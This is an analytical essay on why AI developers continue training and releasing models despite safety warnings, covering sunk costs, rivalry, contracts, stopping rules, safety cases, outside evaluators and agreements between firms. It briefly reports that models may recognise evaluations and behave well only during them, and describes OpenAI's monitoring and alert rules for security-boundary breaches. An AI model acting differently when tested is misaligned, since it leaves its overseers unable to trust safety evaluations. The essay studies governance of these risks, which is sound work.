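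The possibility that a rival will build the model can change what is best for the world, but only under certain conditions. Suppose there is room for only one such model, and if the company halts, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds it instead. If the rival is equally careful, halting leaves the world with an expected loss of $846 billion, which is less than the $940 billion expected if the company continues. If the rival's model is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, its expected loss is $1,940 billion. Halting then leaves the world with 90% of that, or $1,746 billion, so the careful company should continue.

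That calculation assumes the rival stays out if the careful company goes ahead. In practice, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all develop models at the same time. So a company that continues mostly adds its own risk to its rivals' risk, unless staying in the lead lets it influence how carefully they work.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Some of the explanations predict different behaviour.

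| Why the company continues | Would a newcomer given the same assets free continue? | Do companies that have spent less halt more readily? | Would a new leader halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost bias | No | Yes | More often |
| Expected profit | Yes | Usually, because they expect less profit | No |
| Fear of a rival | Yes | No | No |
| Contracts | Only if it also takes on the contracts | Only if they have also promised less | No |
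| Option value | Yes | No | No |
| Managers' careers | No | Yes | More often |
| External costs | Yes | No | No |
| Disbelief in the danger | If it disbelieves the warning too | No | If the new leader believes the warning |

If a company examines bad news more closely than good news, or loosens its stopping thresholds as its spending grows, something other than the evidence is probably affecting its judgement.

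### Would a newcomer continue?

One test is whether a newcomer with no losses to recover and no mistake to hide would continue the project. The newcomer should also be free to sell the assets, since the choice is between continuing and taking the salvage value. If the newcomer would still continue, sunk-cost bias and career concerns aren't needed to explain the original company's decision.

Companies that didn't build data centres pay to use them. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing until 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic had sunk nothing in that capacity. It could cancel most of its earlier contracts with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, so it will have to keep deciding whether the capacity is worth the price.

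The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November were newcomers too, and they had access to the company's warnings about AI. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted by CBS News, said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. Enough investors expected a profit that the shares sold anyway.

Both examples suggest that continuing looks profitable even to people with no past spending to justify. This is good evidence that sunk costs alone don't keep the AI industry going. But it is only indirect evidence about any particular warning, because these newcomers were investing in the whole business. They would also bear almost none of the harm to outsiders, so their willingness to invest doesn't show that continuing is right.

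### Do companies with less invested halt more readily?

If companies that have spent more on a project are more likely to continue it after a warning, that alone doesn't show sunk-cost bias. Companies spend more when they expect to earn more, so the biggest spenders also have the most to lose by stopping.

Suppose a small developer expects $30 billion from AI and plans to spend $10 billion, while a large one expects $300 billion and plans to spend $100 billion. Halfway through, both learn of a danger that would cost either of them $40 billion on average in lawsuits and lost customers if they finish. The small developer would now lose $15 billion by finishing ($30 billion minus the $5 billion still to spend and the $40 billion), so it halts. The large one would gain $210 billion, so it continues. An observer would see the company with ten times the sunk cost continue despite the warning, although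 neither company had considered its past spending.

Guenzel avoided this problem by using cost changes that came from chance. An equivalent for AI would be to compare two developers that order the same chips, one of which pays 10% more because exchange rates move after it signs. If the developers that paid more were slower to halt after similar warnings across many such pairs, sunk costs would be the likely reason. Nobody has found enough cases to try this.

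The public record allows only a crude comparison of Anthropic and Google. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors by the time of its prospectus. Google plans to spend about 20 times that amount on data centres and equipment in 2026 alone. Anthropic announced several halts of training and releases, and Google announced none, as sunk-cost bias would predict.

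But the two companies differ in almost every other way. Anthropic's founders control it and have warned about AI for years. Google may have halted work without saying so. OpenAI paused its training more than once and has also signed some of the largest computing contracts. Three companies that differ this much can't provide a useful test.

### Would a new leader halt?

Guenzel's study offers the best evidence on new leaders. An increase in purchase cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate at which firms sold what they had bought by 13% while the chief executive who made the purchase was still in charge. After that executive left, the reduction was 7% and barely distinguishable from chance. Leaders seem to be influenced more by costs incurred under their own leadership.

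Escalation can continue after a change of leader, though. Whyte (1993) points out that President Johnson escalated the Vietnam War although he wasn't responsible for the original decision. A new leader who continues a project may therefore still be escalating, and one who stops it may just have different beliefs about the danger.

A change of leader isolates the effect of past responsibility only if the old leader left for an unrelated reason, such as illness. Anthropic's founders still run it and Mark Zuckerberg still runs Meta, so neither company has had such a change. In Texas, the new governor wants to stop data-centre building, but the voters who elected her knew her views and had their own complaints about data centres. Her election is therefore better evidence of those complaints than of the effect of changing leaders.

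### Does bad news get more scrutiny than good news?

Even honest staff can weaken a warning by checking it more carefully than they would check good news. Suppose a dangerous model fails a safety test 30% of the time. If the company suspects a fault in the setup whenever the model fails, repeats the test and accepts the second result, it will record a failure only 9% of the time (30% of 30%). Each repeat may seem reasonable, but together they remove 70% of the warnings. The company could avoid this by repeating passed tests just as often.

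Sunk-cost bias and career worries both predict that a company will check bad results more closely than good ones. A company that sincerely doubts the danger would do the same, because it is sensible to ask for more proof of a surprising result. An auditor could tell bias from sincere doubt by looking at how the company treats surprising good news. If a model passes a test that engineers expected it to fail, an unbiased company should check that result closely too.

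AI companies have a specific reason to check good test results. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which severely limits what it can learn about their safety. A model that detects a test may behave well only during it, so a pass can be less informative than a failure.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Developers must also present a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that a model can fail review, but the company hasn't published how many models it has reviewed or how often it repeated a test after a bad result.

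A company also finds less bad news if it spends less on looking for it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Wang and Soni. Nobody knows what the right share is, so the figure doesn't demonstrate bias. A decline in the share as Anthropic's commitments grew would be better evidence of it.

### Do the thresholds move?

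Both leading American AI developers have changed their stopping rules as the stakes rose. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in September 2023 Anthropic, then valued at about $4 billion, promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, when it was worth far more, it replaced the promise with published safety goals and grades its own progress on them.

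Applying the old and new rules to the same event is one way to tell whether a change like this matters. KSAT reports that in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that AI, now helping with its own research and development, might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The 2023 promise would have required a pause in development after that event. The 2026 policy lets Anthropic choose whether to pause, so the threshold did become looser.

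The critic's essay argues in its title that the company kept the promises it could afford. That explanation would fit the pursuit of expected profit better than sunk-cost bias, since a valuation measures future earnings. Anthropic's spending, value and competition all grew between 2023 and 2026, and each could have led it to drop the promise. Its understanding of the risks also changed, and a company should change a rule it learns was badly designed.

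OpenAI's case looks more suspicious at first, though some of its rules became stricter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, just after Astra had come close to the Critical hacking threshold. A company that rewrites its limits as it reaches them may be loosening them so it can continue. But the November post describes new requirements, including no live internet access during frontier training.

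The explanation for Opus 5.5 is harder to judge because Anthropic gave its reason for exempting current models when it announced a model it was already selling. If a company names the models that a limit covers before it has a model ready, it can't draw the line to suit a product. The same applies to any threshold. A rule change is most suspicious when it comes after a bad test result and before a large payment, and least suspicious when it comes before both.

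### Would executives keep building to save their careers?

*What Does AI Say About The Hyperscalers’ Decision*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that the heads of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would keep building data centres even if they privately came to think that the spending wouldn't pay off. If they stopped, they would have to admit that they had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars, and would probably lose their jobs. If they carried on, they might turn out to be right. The piece makes a similar argument about fund managers, who risk being fired if they avoid AI shares that keep rising. If they buy the shares and everyone loses money together, they can say that nobody could have known.

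This is a reasonable application of the reputation models, in which managers hide a bad choice from future employers. But the piece's evidence is that three chatbots, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, all predicted that the executives would probably continue.

The author's question already contained most of the answer. It described executives who thought further investment had little chance of paying off, and who faced dismissal and "professional humiliation" if they admitted the mistake. The author concedes that he may have "loaded the deck". Gemini also called the result "The Sunk Cost Fallacy", but an executive who continues a project they know will fail, in order to keep their job, isn't committing that fallacy.

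An experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini model shows how much such answers depend on the question. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the model Staw's 1976 investment problem. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the available $20 million, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when it had inherited the choice. This is the opposite of what Staw found.

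The model then played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was going through a divorce and he had a child's college fees to pay. This time the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The prompt combined all these pressures, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

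When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated 99% of the time, compared with 46% when one had the final say. Other researchers got different results with simpler questions. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which chatbots recommended continuing failing projects once the question mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping.

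Chatbots learn from what people have written, including decades of articles on escalation, so their answers may repeat the theory and are weak evidence of what a particular executive would do.

Decisions by real companies are better evidence, and they don't clearly support the careers argument. The opinion piece makes an exception for Zuckerberg, who largely controls Meta and kept his job after losing $80 billion on the metaverse, his virtual-reality project. If fear of dismissal kept the hyperscalers building, Meta should have been quicker to cut spending than Microsoft. But in late October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by about $20 billion, while Meta raised the lower end of its range. This is weak evidence against the careers argument, since it is only one round of forecasts.

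Guenzel's study of mergers also provides evidence against the reputation explanation. Executives with many working years ahead have the most reason to protect their reputations, yet the sunk-cost effect was no stronger in the youngest quarter of chief executives. He concluded that the executives' own psychology was a more likely cause, although he couldn't exclude pressure from directors who cared about the money already spent.

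A safety warning may also threaten careers less than a warning about profits. An executive who halts a release because testers have found a danger doesn't have to say that building the data centres was a mistake, since the chips can run other models. The executive could even present the decision as responsible leadership, as Amodei did with Anthropic's training delay.

### What the evidence can and cannot rule out

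The public record weakens some explanations, but it can't identify a single cause.

| Explanation | Can the 2026 record rule it out? | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost bias | As the only cause, yes; as a small influence, no | Someone with no past in the project decides |
| Expected profit | No | Nothing needs to, unless outsiders bear the harm |
| Fear of a rival | No | A halt that binds rivals, with inspections |
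| Contracts | For short training halts, yes; for a long halt of sales, no | Contracts that reduce payments during a halt |
| Option value | For general release, mostly; for small tests, no | A fixed budget and a test that the model can fail |
| Managers' careers | At Anthropic and Meta, mostly; elsewhere, no | Protection for executives who stop |
| External costs | No | Liability, insurance or regulation |
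| Disbelief in the danger | In AI risk generally, yes at Anthropic; in a particular warning, no | Evidence from independent testers |

Chip contracts can't explain why a company would refuse to pause training briefly, because it can use the chips it is paying for to serve customers. Anthropic's founders control the company, so they have little reason to fear dismissal. A company that warns its own investors about the danger can't claim never to have taken that danger seriously, although it may still think that a given model is safe.

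Some direct evidence supports fear of rivals as a reason for continuing. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on November 30 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. A company that wanted only to protect its past spending would have little reason to suggest this, because an industry-wide halt could cut the resale value of its chips far more than halting alone would. However, making a proposal takes little effort, and strict requirements could also keep out smaller competitors.

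The remedies differ because each changes a different part of the calculation. In the example with a 1% chance of catastrophe, replacing the chief executive would do nothing about external costs, because a successor would also expect the company to gain $50 billion. Making the company liable for the whole $100,000 billion would turn that gain into an expected loss of $940 billion, but only if the company could pay. A company worth $1,000 billion can't, so the threat of lawsuits would leave its calculation almost unchanged.

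Liability also fails if the company's leaders don't believe the warning. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million would expect to pay only $0.1 billion, even with unlimited liability. An independent estimate would help, but it wouldn't persuade a company that already accepted the 1% estimate and was leaving others to bear the harm. A common halt would remove the fear of falling behind, but it wouldn't help a company that couldn't pay its suppliers.

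Outsiders will rarely know which of these reasons led a company to continue, and its own leaders may not know either. That favours remedies that don't depend on the motive. A regulator with reliable evidence and the power to halt a training run or a release could overrule a company whether it was biased, protecting its managers or passing the harm to others. The regulator would still have to worry about rivals abroad, and the company would still owe its suppliers.

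## Stopping rules and contracts that make a halt easier

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not given any regulator the power to stop a training run. Whether a run stops therefore depends mostly on the rules AI companies write for themselves, the outsiders they let in, and their contracts with suppliers. Each of these counters some causes of escalation but does little about others.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

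A stopping rule written before a project begins should be free of sunk-cost bias and career worries, because nobody yet has money to recover or a mistake to hide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three company policies that set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were too weak. The companies could also revise the policies as they learned more about the risks, which is sensible but lets a company change a rule just when the rule would stop it.

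Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety rules since 2023. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation in June of why it was reluctant to pause alone.

The new condition is a concession to the fear of rivals. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a large lead, and it is least likely to have one when competition puts the most pressure on it to cut corners. When Anthropic believed it was several months ahead, it held Mythos back until June, so the policy may still have some effect.

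Critics such as Tech Trenches concluded that Anthropic keeps its promises only while they are not too burdensome. Amodei has since argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He meant this as a reason for binding laws, but it also counts against the rewrite, in which Anthropic had gone back on such a commitment nine months earlier.

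A company could make its rules harder to weaken by applying any looser version only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. Managers facing a bad test result would then gain nothing by loosening the rules.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability. OpenAI didn't wait for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. This is a good way to apply such a rule, because managers who doubt a warning can keep asking for proof for a long time.

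OpenAI's risk framework has two weaknesses, both of which appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management decides, so the people who approved the spending also decide whether to act on a warning. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk doesn't increase. If every company had such a clause, one company lowering its standards could give others a reason to lower theirs.

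### Making the project prove that it is safe

On September 28, during its pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI proposes using them earlier, during training.

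Safety cases put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so delay and indecision favour caution. But the team that wants to continue will probably write the safety case, and can make the same optimistic mistakes in it as in a budget. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level.

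According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each case would be reviewed by several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. If they all relied on the same optimistic report, the figure could be as low as 50%. Their bonuses and reputations may also depend on the same model.

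The guidelines would also count safety cases and incident response in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of a run. This gives those managers a reason to care about safety, but it could also discourage them from reporting incidents. The bank lenders who resisted lower risk ratings for their borrowers had a similar motive. The reviews would need to reward people for reporting problems early, even when they were at fault.

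The alert rule leaves managers the least time to talk themselves out of a halt. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The September guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

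False alarms could weaken this rule. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 100 false alarms for each real one and would soon learn to clear alerts quickly. OpenAI tries to prevent this by passing suspicious activity from detectors that use little compute to more thorough automated investigators, so that fewer false alarms reach people. An outside check of a sample of dismissed alerts would show whether staff were dismissing real ones.

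### Outsiders who can look inside

Since October, six employees of METR have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

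Embedded evaluators help when project owners hide bad news, as the owners of the Summer nuclear plant did with a Bechtel report. Evaluators also help when managers honestly disbelieve a warning, because a second opinion is harder to dismiss than a complaint from their own staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a nonprofit evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften its conclusions without meaning to.

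METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that depends on a threshold is much weaker if only the company decides when a model has crossed it.

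The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. METR's new access may speed up its reviews. If it doesn't, METR will mostly review models that are already on sale.

Public authorities have more formal power, but little of it applies to training. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, but the developer could continue training it elsewhere.

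| Who judges | What they can do | Can they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | No, management decides |
| Senior managers, under OpenAI's guidelines | Veto a training run | Yes, but they work for the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Publish findings, with limited redactions | No |
| State of California | Fine developers that break its transparency law | No |
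| European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model | Only of a release in Europe |
| Government, under Amodei's proposed law | Block training or release | Yes, if Congress passes it |

The proposal in the last row would change the most. Amodei proposed that public agencies or licensed private testers examine the most advanced models, and that the government be able to block training or release when a model's abilities pass set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Under his proposal, states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies that complied would still be liable for any harm they caused.

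Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the slowdown would not stop the most dangerous advances. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban leaves a company less room to argue that it should continue despite a warning, though someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers.

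### Contracts that cost less to leave

An evaluator can't do much for a company that believes its project should stop but would go bankrupt if it did. One remedy is to sign computing contracts that the company can cancel, as Anthropic did in most of its earlier deals with SpaceX, but such contracts are expensive.

Suppose a company needs computing for five years. A fixed contract costs $10 billion a year, and one it can cancel with 90 days' notice costs $12 billion a year.

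| | Fixed contract | Cancellable contract |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| Permanent halt after two years | $50 billion | $27 billion |

If the company considers only its own costs, the cancellable contract is worth buying when the chance of such a halt is above about 30%. If it could sublet unused computing for half what it paid, the chance would have to be above 56%. Few executives would put the chance that high, so most would choose the fixed contract. Outsiders would benefit from the company's greater freedom to stop, but they pay none of the extra cost.

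A company can get some of this flexibility more cheaply by leasing chips that are useful for inference and insisting on the right to sublet them. This works best when one company halts alone, because rents would fall if companies halted together. It does not help a company that has lost permission to sell any AI service.

A contract could reduce payments during a safety halt and extend the term afterwards. In the earlier example, a company's $10 billion in cash didn't cover a $12 billion lease payment during a one-year ban on its products. If the contract cut payments to 40% during the ban, the company would owe $4.8 billion and end the year with $5.2 billion. The other $7.2 billion would fall due at the end of the lease. Suppliers would want something in return for waiting, but they might rather be paid late than have a customer go bankrupt.

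Defining a safety halt in a contract is difficult. If the company could declare one itself, it would be tempted to do so whenever demand was weak. If the clause required a government order, a company that stopped voluntarily would get no relief, so its managers might continue until forced to stop. A published finding by an evaluator whom both sides had accepted in advance would be a better trigger. It would also give evaluators some influence over halts without the power to order one. Press accounts of Anthropic's contracts mention no such clause.

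Governments could also compensate companies for halting, as New York did when it let LILCO recover most of Shoreham's cost. Compensation weakens the opposition of owners and lenders, whatever their reasons for wanting to continue. But promising full compensation in advance encourages companies to build too much. Suppose a $10 billion data centre would be worth $11.5 billion, with a 20% chance that a halt makes it worthless. Its expected value is $9.2 billion, less than it costs to build. If the government promised to repay the whole cost after a halt, the company would expect $11.2 billion and go ahead, whereas a promise to repay 30% would raise the expected value to only $9.8 billion, still too little to justify building. Partial compensation for existing projects, and none for those begun after a warning, would avoid most of the problem.

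### Agreements between rivals

A contract with a supplier cannot protect a company from its competitors. Suppose that a three-month wait would cost a developer $15 billion if its rivals carried on and $4 billion if they waited too, and that in either case it would reduce the developer's expected losses from accidents by $6 billion. The developer would lose $9 billion by waiting alone, so it continues, but it would gain $2 billion if everyone waited. An agreement that its rivals believed in would therefore be enough to make it stop.

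If most of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers, however, waiting might save the developer only $1 billion. It would then lose $3 billion by waiting even if everyone waited, and so would rivals in the same position. None of them would want an agreement to wait, although the public would. Agreements among companies are therefore a good way to deal with fear of rivals, but external costs need a law.

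According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. He also suggested a simpler arrangement after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, in which Anthropic would release no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its models or someone else caught up. A company gives up little in a conditional halt like this if its rivals also hold back, and the halt ends if they don't. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

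Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has more faith in competition. He argues that companies copy responsible practices when those practices attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. This probably works for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as giving evaluators access. It is less likely to work for a long halt, because customers who want the best model will go to whichever company has it. Amodei's request for a law suggests that he doesn't expect reputation to be enough.

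Any common limit also needs a measure that works for every company. On November 30, OpenAI proposed basing limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer near the limit could therefore make its model much more capable without improving its score. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

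### AI models as advisers

Companies increasingly use AI models to help with their decisions, and an adviser with no past spending or career to protect might help them avoid escalation. Experiments with OpenAI's o4-mini by Barkett and colleagues gave mixed results. The model did not escalate when it decided alone, but it did when two copies decided as equals or when it played a character whose career was at stake. In another 2,000 of the 6,500 trials, it advised an executive who had made the first investment himself. In 500 of these trials, the division he had chosen had done badly and he wanted to reinvest in it, and the model never agreed.

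That is encouraging for anyone who wants an adviser that can say no. But the paper also reports that the model backed only 63 of 500 executives who wanted to move money out of a failing division. Either the model disagreed with almost everyone, and so gave these executives bad advice, or the paper mislabelled what it counted.

Another reason to doubt the results for pairs is that the paper's averages are inconsistent. The paper reports that pairs in which one model had the final say gave consumer products, one of the two divisions, 46% of the money on average, and that pairs of equals gave it 99%. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the paper gives 49%. The experiment that put the character's career at stake had no version without the personal pressures, so the researchers could only compare its result with an even split. The model may have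 been playing the role it was given.

*CogBias*, a 2026 paper, tested three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It gave each model pairs of questions that differed only in whether they contained a detail likely to bias the answer. On questions about judgement, that detail moved answers by an average of 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 points respectively on a 100-point scale. These averages combine sunk costs with three other biases, including a preference for the status quo, so the effect of sunk costs alone could be larger or smaller.

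The models' answers to the judgement questions were 4.4 points less accurate when the instructions warned against mental shortcuts than when they encouraged them. Telling an AI adviser to ignore sunk costs may therefore not prevent the bias. Altering the models' internal signals worked better, cutting the share of biased answers by 26–32%, but doing this for judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 points.

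All four models are old for this field. The o4-mini version dates from April 2025, and the other three came out in 2024. Neither paper tested any models released in 2026, and Barkett and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later generations. Newer models may reason better about past spending, or they may simply be better at recognising a famous experiment.

A company can check its own adviser without waiting for new studies by asking about the same halt twice. One version should include the amount already spent and the name of the executive who approved the spending, and the other should omit both. The remaining costs, salvage value and safety evidence should be identical in the two versions. If the recommendation changes, the company should disregard it and ask why.
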